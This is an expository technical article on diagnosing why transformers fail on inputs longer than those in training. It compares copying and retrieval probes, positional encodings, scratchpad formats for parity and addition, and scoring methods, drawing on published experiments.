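# Copying and retrieval probes: telling a failed position lookup from a failed algorithm in transformers

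## How a transformer finds earlier tokens, and why failure on longer inputs is ambiguous

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or other symbols. The transformers discussed here generate their output one token at a time, computing each token from all the tokens before it. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Researchers also train small transformers from scratch on a single task, such as adding two numbers, copying a string or computing the parity of a bit string (whether it has an odd or even number of 1s), because this lets them control exactly what is in the training data.

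In such experiments, models often do well up to the longest input in their training data and badly soon after. Length generalization is the ability to solve inputs longer than any seen in training. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained models of about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, most with inputs up to length 20, and tested them up to length 40. Accuracy within the training range was perfect or close to it on most tasks. Beyond that range it fell by an amount that depended on how the model represented token order.

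Each step of addition or parity requires a transformer to fetch earlier tokens and then compute with them, so failure on longer inputs could come from either part. Copying and retrieval probes are simple tasks that require fetching and almost nothing else. What we can learn from a probe depends on how the transformer fetches tokens.

### Attention and positional encoding

The fetching happens in attention, the mechanism on which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the architecture. The model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the key of each token it can see, by a dot product, and a function named softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is the sum of the values under those weights:

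$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Reading one particular earlier token means putting nearly all the weight on it. A layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned queries, keys and values.

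The formula does not include token order, so if queries and keys depend only on what the tokens are, a 7 at the start of a number gets the same score as a 7 at the end. A positional encoding adds information about position. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, write the score between a token at position $i$ and an earlier one at position $j$ as the sum of a part that depends on the two tokens and a part that depends on $i$ and $j$. This split is useful for what follows, though real encodings do not always separate so neatly.

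With learned absolute positions, the model has a trainable vector for each position and adds it to the token's vector there. The vectors for positions beyond the longest training input get no training. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a single head on inputs of 8 to 16 tokens to return the token just before the last one. Accuracy was 100% within that range and about 7% outside it, where guessing gives 5%.

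RoPE (rotary position embedding) rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Their dot product depends on the difference between the two angles, so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens (derived in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, 2026). A rule such as "read the token three back" therefore works the same way at any length. Wen, Zhang and colleagues note in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) that most leading language models use RoPE.

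ALiBi (attention with linear biases) favours recent tokens by subtracting a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the token's distance. Because the penalty always grows with distance, a single head cannot use it to pick out a token in the middle of the input. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, an ALiBi head could fetch the adjacent token but not the one two positions back.

NoPE means using no positional encoding. The model can still infer order because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The fifth token, for example, averages over five items and the ninth over nine. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a first layer can recover absolute positions from this and that later layers can turn them into relative distances.

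An encoding that carries a rule to longer inputs does not guarantee a clean read there. Softmax weights must add up to one, so every extra token takes a little weight from the right one. If each wrong token gets on average a fraction $r$ of the weight on the target, the target's own weight in an input of $L$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,r}$$

Singh and colleagues derived this form and found that $r$ was nearly constant across the lengths they tested, at roughly 0.01 for a RoPE head reading three tokens back. At that value, the target gets 87% of the weight in an input of 16 tokens. If $r$ stayed the same at 1,000 tokens, the target would get about 9%, although attention would still peak there.

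### Position lookup and content lookup

A model can find a token by its position or by its content. Take the string `f b f c d`. "Return the fourth token" is a position lookup, and the answer is `c` regardless of the other tokens. "Return the token after `c`" is a content lookup, and the answer is `d` wherever the pair `c d` occurs in the string. Repeated tokens don't affect a position lookup, but they can make a content lookup ambiguous. "Return the token after `f`" has two possible answers, `b` and `c`, because `f` appears twice.

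Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024), in *Your Context Is Not an Array*, call the same pair index-based and content-based addressing. The distinction is older than the transformer, and *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization* (2023) traces it to Neural Turing Machines, networks from 2014 with an external memory.

The best-known mechanism for content lookup is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and copies the token that followed it. Given `g r t m g r`, it finds the first `g r` and predicts `t`. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can copy a whole string this way. The model matches the part it has already copied to the same stretch of the source, copies the next token, and repeats. A short stretch is usually enough to identify the place in a random string, but no stretch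 identifies it in a long run of identical letters.

A standard induction head needs two layers. The first records, at each token, which token came before it, and the second searches those records for a match to the current token. The first layer therefore does a position lookup, always one step back, so lookup by position and lookup by content are less separate inside a model than their definitions suggest. For longer inputs, what matters is whether the lookup distance stays the same.

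In most algorithmic tasks it does not. Suppose a model receives `1 1 0 1 0 =` and must write five tokens, with the nth token depending on the nth bit. When it is about to write its fourth token, the last token it can see is the third one it wrote, and the fourth bit is five places before that. The distance is five at every step because the string has five bits, and it would be forty with forty bits. A model trained on strings of at most 20 bits has never had to look 21 places back in this layout.

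Han and colleagues studied a single head that uses position alone. They proved that with a relative encoding such as RoPE, and provided one distance always scores strictly highest, the head carries a task over to longer inputs only if the required distance settles on one value. Reading the previous token meets this condition, but copying and reversing a string do not. This probably explains part of an apparent conflict in the evidence. Singh and colleagues, who tested fixed distances, saw RoPE hold up well on longer inputs, while Kazemnejad and colleagues, who tested tasks like copying and addition, ranked it near the bottom, far below NoPE. Their models also had more layers and could use content, so the theorem does not prove that this explains their results.

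### One step of parity and one column of addition

A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. To give the parity of a long string in a single token, it has to process the whole string in one pass, a difficulty that Ebrahimi and colleagues set aside as a separate problem. A scratchpad avoids this difficulty by having the model write out intermediate results before its answer, so that each new token requires only one step of the procedure.

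For parity, the natural scratchpad is the running parity, which is the parity of the bits so far. For `1 1 0 1 0` it is `1 0 0 1 1`. At each step, the model must read the current bit, read the previous running parity, and combine them by XOR, which gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. At the fourth step, the current bit is 1 and the previous running parity is 0, so the model should write 1. It could fail to do so in several ways.

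| What happens at the fourth step | Bit used | Running parity used | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every operation succeeds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The model reads the third bit instead of the fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The model reads its first output instead of its latest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both reads succeed, but the model applies AND instead of XOR | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three failures produce the same wrong token because a bit has only one wrong value. Reading the wrong position can also produce the correct token, as it would have here if the third bit had been a 1. On random bits, this happens half the time. A single error also flips every later running parity until a second error flips them back, so the final answer can be correct after an even number of errors.

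Addition has more possible wrong answers, but its errors are not much easier to diagnose. Kazemnejad and colleagues use the sum 53726 + 1917 as an example. The units column gives 6 + 7 = 13, so the model writes 3 and carries 1. In the tens column it has to read the 2, the 1 and the carry, add them to get 4, and record a new carry of 0. If it writes 3 instead, a reader who sees only that digit cannot tell which of three errors occurred. The model may have failed to find the carry. It may have found the carry but left it out of the sum, which is an arithmetic error. Or it may have counted columns from the left, taken the second digit of each number, and correctly computed 3 + 9 + 1 = 13.

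### The diagnostic idea and the dispute over it

The simplest way to separate reading from computing is to have the model copy the input. Given `1 1 0 1 0 =`, it outputs the bits themselves instead of their running parity. At each step it needs the same bit as in the parity task, at the same distance and among the same input tokens, but it has no parity to track and no XOR to apply. If copying also fails at the length where parity fails, the model apparently cannot find the bits, which would explain the parity failure without a faulty XOR. If copying succeeds at that length, the fault is more likely in the rest of the parity step.

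A transformer can fail to retrieve an earlier token even when the task requires no other computation. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) includes a task that consists only of returning the token at a designated position. Average accuracy was 60% on inputs ten times the training length, although some setting of the model's parameters solves the task. Retrieval fails because the parameters are not precise enough. The designated position's score has to stay close to the highest score, but the effects of small parameter errors grow with the position, one of them with its square. A change to the model that stopped the squared term from growing with input length raised average accuracy to 85%.

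What a failed probe implies about the full task is a different matter, and researchers disagree about it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that transformers fail at parity on longer inputs because position lookup breaks. They reason that the running parity is always the last token written and XOR is trivial to learn, so the only hard step is finding the current bit.

A second view is that copying mostly tests content matching. A copy repeats its source, so an induction head can find each next token by matching the preceding text, without looking up a position. A running parity does not repeat the input bits, so such a head has nothing reliable to match. Wen and colleagues conjecture that language models do copy in roughly this way. If they are right, success at copying is weak evidence of position lookup, and failure may be due more to repeated text within the source than to length.

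A third view is that the same limits on what transformers learn from short examples affect both the lookup and the algorithm, so both can fail together without one causing the other. Much of the support for this view comes from C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, which theorists use to predict which tasks transformers learn in a way that generalizes to longer inputs.

On the fourth view, longer inputs can harm performance on a task even when the model retrieves every token it needs. A successful retrieval probe therefore would not show that the algorithm is at fault.

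## The probe tasks and what each one requires

To interpret a probe, we need to know which input token it requires at each step and how the model could find that token. In the table, $n$ is the length of the input string and $t$ is the output step, starting at $t=1$.

| Probe | Input | Output | Input position to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward copy | `4 7 9 8` | `4 7 9 8` | $t$ |
| Reverse copy | `4 7 9 8` | `8 9 7 4` | $n+1-t$ |
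| Return the k-th token | `4 7 9 8`, k = 3 | `9` | $k$ |
| Return the k-th token from the end | `4 7 9 8`, k = 3 | `7` | $n+1-k$ |
| Token right of a unique query | `g r t m r p`, query `t` | `m` | one after the `t` |
| Token left of a unique query | `g r t m r p`, query `t` | `r` | one before the `t` |
| Token right of the first occurrence | `g r t m r p`, query `r` | `t` | one after the first `r` |
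| Token right of the last occurrence | `g r t m r p`, query `r` | `p` | one after the last `r` |
| Token left of the first occurrence | `g r t m r p`, query `r` | `g` | one before the first `r` |
| Token left of the last occurrence | `g r t m r p`, query `r` | `m` | one before the last `r` |
| Keyed retrieval | `a 3 b 7 c 1`, query `b` | `7` | one after the key `b` |

The left and right retrieval tasks follow *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025). Matching the query's content is enough when the query occurs once, but when it occurs several times, the model must also identify the first or last match. The paper's C-RASP analysis predicts length generalization for the first occurrence but not for the last. Keyed retrieval is the unique-query task with the string arranged in key-value pairs. If keys and values come from separate sets, a query can never match a value.

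Forward copying comes in two versions. In unique-token copying, every token differs, as in `4 7 9 8`, so the token just written identifies the next one. In repeated-token copying, tokens can recur, as in `4 7 4 4`, where a 4 comes before a 7, before another 4 and before the end of the string. Both versions require the model to read position $t$ at step $t$, and they differ only in how much the content helps. This varies a great deal within repeated-token copying, where Guo and colleagues use random letters, long runs of repeated letters, and strings of a single letter. The model must also stop after $n$ tokens, which it can get wrong even if it reads every token correctly.

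### How far back each probe reaches

A forward copy has to look back by the length of the input, just as running parity does. To compare this with the other probes, suppose the input occupies positions 1 to $n$, a separator sits at $n+1$, and output token $t$ goes to position $n+1+t$. When the model is about to write that token, the last one it can see is at $n+t$. A forward copy needs the token at position $t$, so the distance back is

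$$(n+t)-t=n$$

Fixed wording between input and output, such as the "Output" label in the layout Wen and colleagues describe, adds a constant but does not remove the $n$.

For a reverse copy, the distance is

$$(n+t)-(n+1-t)=2t-1$$

In a reverse copy, the distance back to the token being copied depends on the step but not on the string's length. Suppose a model trains on strings of up to 20 tokens and we test it on 40. Every step of a forward copy then needs a distance that never occurred in training. The first 20 steps of a reverse copy need distances of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 39, which all occurred in training, and only the later steps need new ones. Reversal isn't necessarily easier to learn, though, because the model still has to change the distance at every step.

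A shift task avoids both difficulties. Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer, four-head model to output, at each position, the token three places earlier. After training on lengths up to 16, the version with RoPE was 100% accurate at length 48, while the version with learned absolute positions fell to 37%. Success on this task is weak evidence that a model can copy, because the distance is always three.

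Pretrained language models can be worse at counting from the end of a list than from the start, so distance to the target alone does not predict their accuracy. If a question about the $k$-th token directly follows a string of $n$ tokens, the target is $n+1-k$ places back when we count from the start and only $k$ places back when we count from the end, which should suit a relative encoding better. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3.5 family on retrieving items from lists of 20 letters. Between the smallest model and one with 9 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 83.9% when counting from the start, but only from 5.8% to 16.1% when counting from the end.

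Their tentative explanation is that the model numbers the items as it reads them, so it can use those numbers directly for a forward question but has to subtract for a backward one. If so, "return the k-th token from the end" requires a small calculation as well as a lookup, at least for these models.

### A graded series of copying tasks

In *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea designed a series of tasks that make the lookup harder in small steps. They used recurrent models rather than transformers, with one network reading the input, another writing the output, and attention connecting the two. Input positions and output steps are counted separately, so a forward copy reads input position $t$ at output step $t$, and the difference is zero at every length. Forward copy, the easiest task in their series, is therefore harder for the transformers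 discussed here, where the distance is $n$.

Copy reproduces the input in order, and Reverse Copy reproduces it backwards. In both, the output step determines which input position to read, provided that the model can count from the end of the input for Reverse Copy. ReCopy removes this regularity by repeating each digit a number of times that depends on the digit: once for 0 to 3, three times for 4 to 6, and five times for 7 to 9. The input `4 7 2` becomes `4 4 4 7 7 7 7 7 2`. The model needs the third digit to write the ninth token here, but it might need another if the first digit were different. If every digit were repeated three times, the step number would again determine the position.

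In the inverse task, Inv ReCopy, the model starts from the long string and recovers `4 7 2`, so it has to skip ahead by one, three or five places. ReCopy and Inv ReCopy also have reversed versions. In PosRetrieve, each input digit is an index into the input itself, counting from zero. Given `2 0 3 1`, the model writes `2:3; 0:2; 3:1; 1:0;`, because position 2 holds a 3, position 0 holds a 2, and so on.

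Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained models on 10,000 strings of 5 to 10 digits and compared several kinds of attention. Content attention uses only what the tokens are. Relative attention adds the difference between output step and input position, and its bidirectional version can also reverse the encoded input. OneStep attention tracks a position in the input and, at each step, stays there or moves forward by one. Monotonic attention can move forward by more than one. The table gives the median percentage of entirely correct outputs over five runs at lengths 15, 30 and 100.

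| Attention | Copy | Reverse Copy | ReCopy | Inv ReCopy | PosRetrieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 19.1 / 0 / 0 | 0.05 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Relative | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 43.1 / 0 / 0 | 75.9 / 0 / 0 | not reported |
| Bidirectional relative | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 33.4 / 0 / 0 | 69.8 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| OneStep | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0.1 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
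| Monotonic | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 98.8 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea argue that ReCopy adds only one difficulty to Copy, which is finding a position that the step number does not determine. If a model succeeds at Copy but fails at ReCopy, we can then reasonably attribute the failure to that difficulty.

The results support this explanation, because in each case a change aimed at the suspected difficulty removed the failure. Relative attention copied perfectly at length 100 but failed every ReCopy string at length 30. OneStep attention, which can wait at a digit while the model repeats it, solved ReCopy completely. It failed on the inverse task, which requires skipping several places at once. Monotonic attention can skip, and it solved the inverse too.

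The tasks also differ in other ways. With random digits, a ReCopy output is on average 2.8 times as long as the input, so there are more chances to make a mistake. The model also has to learn the repetition rule and keep count. Output length can't be the whole explanation, because relative attention also failed at length 30 on the inverse task, where the output is shorter than the input.

PosRetrieve is less informative. All five kinds of attention tested on it, including an older one not in the table, scored between 70.6% and 100% at the training lengths and 0% at length 15. The indices are single digits, so even in a string of 100 digits they point only to the first ten places. But the model must first find the current index and then read the digit at the place it points to, and either read could have failed.

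The same experiments included a task that requires computation and resembles running parity. The input is a three-bit string followed by the names of several functions, and the model writes the result after applying each function in turn. Training used inputs of up to 6 items. Monotonic attention scored 100% at length 7, 98% at length 9 and 29.9% at length 11, even though it copied perfectly at ten times its longest training length. OneStep attention scored 100% at all three lengths in the same kind of network, which suggests that the computation was not the cause of the failure. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea suspect that monotonic attention's freedom to skip made the right reading pattern harder to learn. Monotonic attention's perfect copying therefore did not rule out a reading problem in the full task.

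### Indexing with the index before or after the string

Indexing is the "return the k-th token" probe applied to a string of bits. In *Indexing*, Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) proved that a small transformer needs one layer when the index comes after the string and two when it comes before. "Small" means that the number of parameters grows more slowly than any power of $n$.

When the index comes last, the model outputs the answer at the index token, whose query can contain the index $i$. The construction gives position $k$ the vector $(\cos k, \sin k)$ and the index the vector $(\cos i, \sin i)$. Their dot product is $\cos(k-i)$, which is largest where $k=i$. Multiplying the scores by a large enough constant puts nearly all the attention on that position. The constant may have to be very large, because a position 44 places from the target scores 0.9998 and the target scores 1. The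 proof shows that a solution exists, but not whether training would find one like it.

When the index comes first, the model writes the answer at an end token that starts with no information about the index. In a single layer, the end token's query therefore doesn't depend on $i$, and it divides its attention among the bits in the same proportions for every $i$. This produces a short summary of the string, and a small model cannot fit all $n$ bits into it. A second layer solves this problem by letting the model first mark the right bit. In the first layer, every token attends to the index, and the token at position $i$ marks itself. In the second layer, the end token attends to the marked token.

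Kozachinskiy and colleagues also trained models on strings of 8, 16, 32 and 64 bits, with five runs for each setting. One-layer transformers reached 100% at every length with the index last. With the index first, their best accuracy averaged 76% at 8 bits and 56% at 64, where guessing gives 50%. Two-layer transformers that cannot attend to later tokens reached 100% at 64 bits in all five runs. Recurrent networks found the task easier with the index first. A one-layer GRU learned the 64-bit task in that order, but even a four-layer GRU did not learn it perfectly with the index last.

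None of these results involved inputs longer than those in training. When Kozachinskiy and colleagues doubled the length, average accuracy was close to guessing, at 53.5% for models trained on 8 bits and 50.0% for models trained on 64. The averages include recurrent and other models as well as standard transformers. They are at most weak evidence that position lookup fails on longer inputs, because each model had seen only one length and the positional encoding expressed each position as a fraction of that length, so nothing in training favoured a rule that works at every length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues did not expect the models to learn one, and they caution that failing to learn a task in training is not evidence that the task is impossible.

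Most importantly for diagnosis, moving the index changes the task. A shallow transformer that fails when the index comes first may need another layer, which has little to do with how it represents position.

### Matching the probe to the task

A probe must first match the input length at which the task fails. If a model fails parity at 40 bits, its success at copying 20 bits does not help explain that failure. Matching length is not enough, because the target in a long input may still be close to the end. When Veitsman and colleagues tested retrieval on longer strings, they placed every occurrence of the query in the first half so that the model had to look far back.

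The probe should also use the same tokens as the task. A token often contains several characters, and a question about a single character then requires the model to know what is inside the token. *CharBench* (2025), which tested this kind of indexing, reports that accuracy for GPT-4o, its best-performing model, fell sharply as the token containing the target character got longer. A model could find the right token and still fail such a probe. Veitsman and colleagues avoided this by putting spaces between letters and digits, so that each became one token. They also used the same strings for related retrieval tasks and changed only the expected answer.

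A copying probe cannot always match the algorithmic task's tokens and also avoid repeating them. A unique-token copy of length 40 needs at least 40 different tokens, but parity has only two. The matched probe for parity is therefore a binary copy, in which tokens always repeat, so a failure could come from ambiguous content as well as from distance. A unique-token copy removes the ambiguity but no longer uses parity's input. Running both probes at the same length is more informative than running only one.

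A task's layout determines how far back the model must look, so the probe should keep the layout too. Running parity with one output per bit has the same layout as a forward copy, but addition does not. For example, a model might compute 53726 + 1917 with one token per digit, writing the answer from the units upwards without writing out the carries. For column $t$, counting from the units, the digit of the second number is $2t-1$ places back, exactly as in a reverse copy. The digit of the first number is $2t+q$ places back, where $q$ is the number of digits in the second. In the tens column, the distances are 3 and 8. A forward copy of the whole input would test neither distance. A better probe keeps the sum as it is and asks for one of the two numbers in reverse.

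Finally, the probe and the parity task should have outputs of comparable length. A 40-token copy is a fair comparison for a 40-token scratchpad. If the model must give the parity in a single token, one-token retrieval is closer in form than a copy, which spreads the work over 40 steps that each require much less. Retrieval is still not a full match, since it depends on only one input bit rather than all of them.

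### Separate training, joint training and prompting

Most small-scale studies train one model on copying and another on an algorithmic task such as parity. The copying result shows whether an architecture, under a particular training procedure, tends to learn a lookup that works on longer inputs. It does not directly show why the parity model failed, because that model is a separate network and may have learned to read its input differently.

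The copying model and the parity model should at least have the same architecture. *Repeat After Me* (2024) reports that transformers trained to copy up to 50 tokens gradually lost accuracy on longer strings, and that the size of the loss depended on the positional encoding. With a modified form of ALiBi, copying was almost perfect up to 1,000 tokens. Successful copying with that encoding would be weak evidence about a parity model that uses RoPE.

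A model trained separately on a task can fail it even when its architecture is capable of it. Veitsman and colleagues trained small RoPE transformers on unique-token copying, and the models did not copy longer strings perfectly. They then trained models to retrieve the token after a query and applied them repeatedly, feeding each answer back as the next query. This copied the longer strings correctly, so there was a RoPE transformer that could copy them, but training directly on copying had not produced one.

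In joint training, one model learns both the probe and the algorithmic task. This brings the comparison closer to the failure we want to explain, but training on the probe may teach the model a lookup it would not have learned from the task alone. The nearest example in this literature is the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained models on a mixture of position questions and then tested them on Python list expressions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model improved from 32.2% to 70.8% when they trained a small set of added weights, but only to 36.2% when they updated all its weights.

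Accuracy on simple forward indexing rose from 93% to 99%. On nested indexing, where the item found is itself the next index, it rose from 6% to 44%. Training on lookup therefore helped with a task that combines two lookups but did not solve it. The mixture contained no parity or addition, so the experiment does not show whether better lookup would fix failures on those tasks.

Prompting tests the same pretrained model on both the probe and the task, without further training. The results apply to that model and may not carry over to transformers trained from scratch. Veitsman and colleagues found that pretrained models copied strings with repeated tokens almost perfectly at lengths up to 50 tokens, but did poorly when they had to retrieve from the first occurrence of a repeated query. Small transformers trained from scratch showed the opposite pattern on inputs longer than those in training.

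A prompted model may also misunderstand the question. Zhang and colleagues gave three worked examples before each question, partly to show whether counting starts at zero or one. As a control, they asked how many items the list contained. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model answered that correctly every time, so an inability to determine the list's length does not explain its failures at counting from the end.

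### Scoring a copy

Exact match is the share of whole outputs that are entirely correct, and per-token accuracy is the share of single tokens that are correct. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it gets all $L$ tokens right with probability $p^L$. With a per-token accuracy of 99.9%, exact match is about 96% at 40 tokens and 37% at 1,000. Exact match can therefore fall sharply as outputs get longer, even if the lookup stays equally reliable at each step.

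A parity task scored on its final bit behaves differently, because a second error cancels the first. If each step of the running parity goes wrong independently with probability $e$, the final bit is correct with probability

$$\frac{1+(1-2e)^L}{2}$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the final parity bit would be correct 96% of the time at 40 bits and 57% at 1,000. At the same error rate, a copy of 1,000 bits would be fully correct 37% of the time. Guessing gets the final parity bit right half the time but almost never produces an exact copy of 40 random bits. The fairest comparison scores the copy and the written-out running parity in the same way, both token by token and as whole outputs.

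Copying errors are often not independent. When Veitsman and colleagues had language models copy long passages of nonsense Latin, almost all errors began at tokens with more than one possible successor in the text, and some continued for a long stretch. Suppose that one copy in 500 goes wrong halfway through and every later token is wrong. Per-token accuracy is then 99.9%, and exact match is 99.8% at any length.

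A single skipped token can also make a copy look much worse than it is. If the source is `0 1 1 0 1 0` and the model writes `0 1 0 1 0`, a position-by-position comparison finds only the first two tokens correct. Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other, is 1 here. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea reported edit distance alongside exact match for a finer comparison.

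## The view that position lookup is what breaks

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute parity failures on longer strings to reading the wrong bit, not to a faulty XOR. If they are right, making the current bit easy to find should restore accuracy on parity without any change to the XOR. It should also help with copying, which also needs the current bit at each step. There is good evidence for the first prediction. The second has been tested less directly because few studies compare copying and arithmetic in similar models.

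### Location attention in recurrent networks

Researchers suspected position lookup in recurrent networks with attention before they studied it in transformers. Dubois, Dagan and colleagues (2019), in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, pointed out that attention by content can imitate attention by position at lengths seen in training. The network that reads the input can store a running count with each token, and the attention can then match on that count. In a longer input, the counts go beyond any seen in training, so the match is likely to fail.

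Their alternative, location attention, calculates where to look. It expresses positions as fractions of the input, from 0 for the first token to 1 for the last. At output step $t$, it centres the attention on

$$\mu_t=\rho_1\,\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}+\rho_2\,\frac{1}{n-1}+\rho_3$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}$ is the average position attended to at the previous step, $1/(n-1)$ is the gap between neighbouring tokens in an input of $n$ tokens, and the network outputs the three weights. With $\rho_1=\rho_2=1$ and $\rho_3=0$, attention moves forward one token. The same weights do this at any length, so the network never has to output a larger number than it did in training.

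Dubois and colleagues tested this on the function task described earlier, in which the model applies a series of named functions to a three-bit string. Training inputs had up to four functions, and the longer test inputs had five to nine. Each extra step still applies one named function to the previous result, so longer inputs require no new kind of computation. With the attention formula used in transformers, the recurrent network's share of entirely correct outputs fell from 100% to 0% when the input grew by three functions. With location attention, the results it wrote were always correct, but it often stopped too early.

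Dubois and colleagues suggest that this termination error occurs because the network also counts its own outputs and becomes more likely to stop once the count passes the training range. The early stops limit what the experiment shows about lookup, because when a network stops after six of nine functions without a mistake, we can't tell whether it would have found the seventh.

Location attention also did much worse when the reading order was more complicated. One version of the task listed the functions in reverse, and another put irrelevant function names before a start marker, so the network had to find the marker by its content and then continue by position. A mixture of content and location attention got no more than 40% of outputs entirely correct with one extra function, and no more than 5% with two. Early stopping caused much of the loss in accuracy in the marker version, but in the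 reversed version the results were often wrong even before the network stopped. *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization* later refined location attention.

### Moving or labelling the bits in parity

Ebrahimi and colleagues studied the question in three pretrained transformers with different position encodings: BLOOMZ-560M (ALiBi), Pythia-410M (RoPE), and OPT-350M (learned absolute positions). They fine-tuned each model on parity with strings of 10 to 20 bits and tested it on strings of up to 60. The models had already seen much longer texts in pretraining, so untrained position vectors are unlikely to explain failures at these lengths.

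With a standard scratchpad, where the running parity follows the whole string, BLOOMZ did little better on longer strings than with no scratchpad. An interleaved format instead put each bit directly before its running parity. The current bit was then always the last token in the context, and the previous running parity was the token before it. With this format, BLOOMZ solved strings of up to 60 bits perfectly, and the other two models gave similar results.

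The interleaved result shows that the model can learn XOR and apply it correctly 60 times in a row when the two bits it needs are next to each other. Difficulty with XOR alone therefore can't explain why the standard scratchpad fails.

Interleaving removes the lookup problem, whereas anchor tokens leave the bits where they were and give the model another way to find them. For each string, Ebrahimi and colleagues placed a different random English token before each bit and repeated that token before the corresponding running parity. To write the third running parity, the model can find the earlier occurrence of the third anchor and read the bit after it, which is a content lookup followed by a move of one place. Anchors also gave perfect results up to 60 bits, whether the model wrote the output anchors itself or the experimenters supplied them.

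Anchors double the length of the sequence, so the current bit is $2n$ places back instead of $n$. At 60 bits, the model was reading 120 places back, though training had never required more than 40. Distance alone therefore does not explain its failure in the standard format.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried four kinds of anchor that lacked some property of the random matching anchors, and all four failed on longer strings. The examples below use the string `1 0 1`, whose running parity is `1 1 0`.

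| Format | Example | Longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scratchpad | `1 0 1 = 1 1 0` | fails |
| Interleaved | `1 1 0 1 1 0` | succeeds |
| Random matching anchors | `cat 1 sun 0 map 1 = cat 1 sun 1 map 0` | succeeds |
| Constant anchors | `# 1 # 0 # 1 = # 1 # 1 # 0` | fails |
| Non-aligned anchors | `cat 1 sun 0 map 1 = pen 1 cup 1 box 0` | fails |
| Cyclic anchors (ten colours in the experiment) | `red 1 blue 0 red 1 = red 1 blue 1 red 0` | fails |
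| Numeric anchors, with `a` for 0 and `b` for 1 | `1 b 2 a 3 b = 1 b 2 b 3 a` | fails |

Constant anchors add as many tokens as random ones, so their failure rules out the possibility that anchors help only by giving the model more room for intermediate computation or a harmless place to put spare attention. Non-aligned anchors give every bit a distinctive neighbour but nothing to match that neighbour with, so making the bits distinguishable isn't enough. Cyclic anchors do match, but a label has to identify a single bit to be useful, and in a 60-bit string each of the ten colours marks six places.

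The failure with numeric anchors is harder to interpret, because these anchors match and never repeat. Labels above 20 were absent from the fine-tuning data, which could explain the failure. But when Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a separate model with English words as anchors and tested it with numbers, accuracy fell but stayed above about 70%, so unfamiliar labels may not be the whole explanation. Numeric anchors also come in the same order in every example, so a model can learn what to do at label 7 and at label 8 separately, without learning the general rule for finding the matching label.

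Performance stayed nearly the same when anchors preceded only every second or third bit, but it declined once the gap exceeded five. With anchors this close, the model has to count only a place or two from the last one. It could evidently still do that in a long string, which suggests that the difficulty is finding the right region rather than counting a short way within it.

### Where the reading goes wrong

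Ebrahimi and colleagues used gradient×input to estimate roughly how much each token influenced each output. The method multiplies a token's representation by the gradient of the output with respect to that representation. For correct running parity, a plot of these estimates should show two diagonal lines, one through the input bits and the other through the running parities. On a 40-bit string, this pattern became scrambled immediately after the 20th output without anchors but remained nearly perfect with them.

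The reading broke down only after the 20th output, the longest training length. The model had probably learned something like a numbered list, in which it read the seventh bit for the seventh output, and so on up to 20, with no rule for the 21st. This is close to the internal count that Dubois and colleagues proposed for recurrent networks. If the model had only learned to look back 10 to 20 places, it should have failed from the first output, because in a 40-bit string the current bit is 40 places back at every step.

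If copying uses the same lookup, a model fine-tuned to copy strings of 10 to 20 bits should copy the first 20 bits of a 40-bit string correctly and then go wrong. Scoring the copy token by token would show where the errors begin, while exact match would show only that the copy failed.

Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test plain copying, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether this happens. Their closest test was the anchored format in which the model wrote the anchors itself. Since the anchors in a string are all different, writing them out in order is a form of unique-token copying, with a running parity after each token. The models did this with up to 60 anchors, although they failed at parity on unlabelled strings of the same length. They could have used content lookup, because each anchor identifies the next. Copying the bits would be a different test, because the tokens would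 repeat.

The attribution maps also don't show whether anything else went wrong. In the maps, the model stops relying on the right bit at about the point where its answers fail, but a model that could no longer carry out any of the procedure could produce the same maps. The anchor results make this less likely for parity, because labels that only helped the model find the bits were enough to restore the rest of the procedure.

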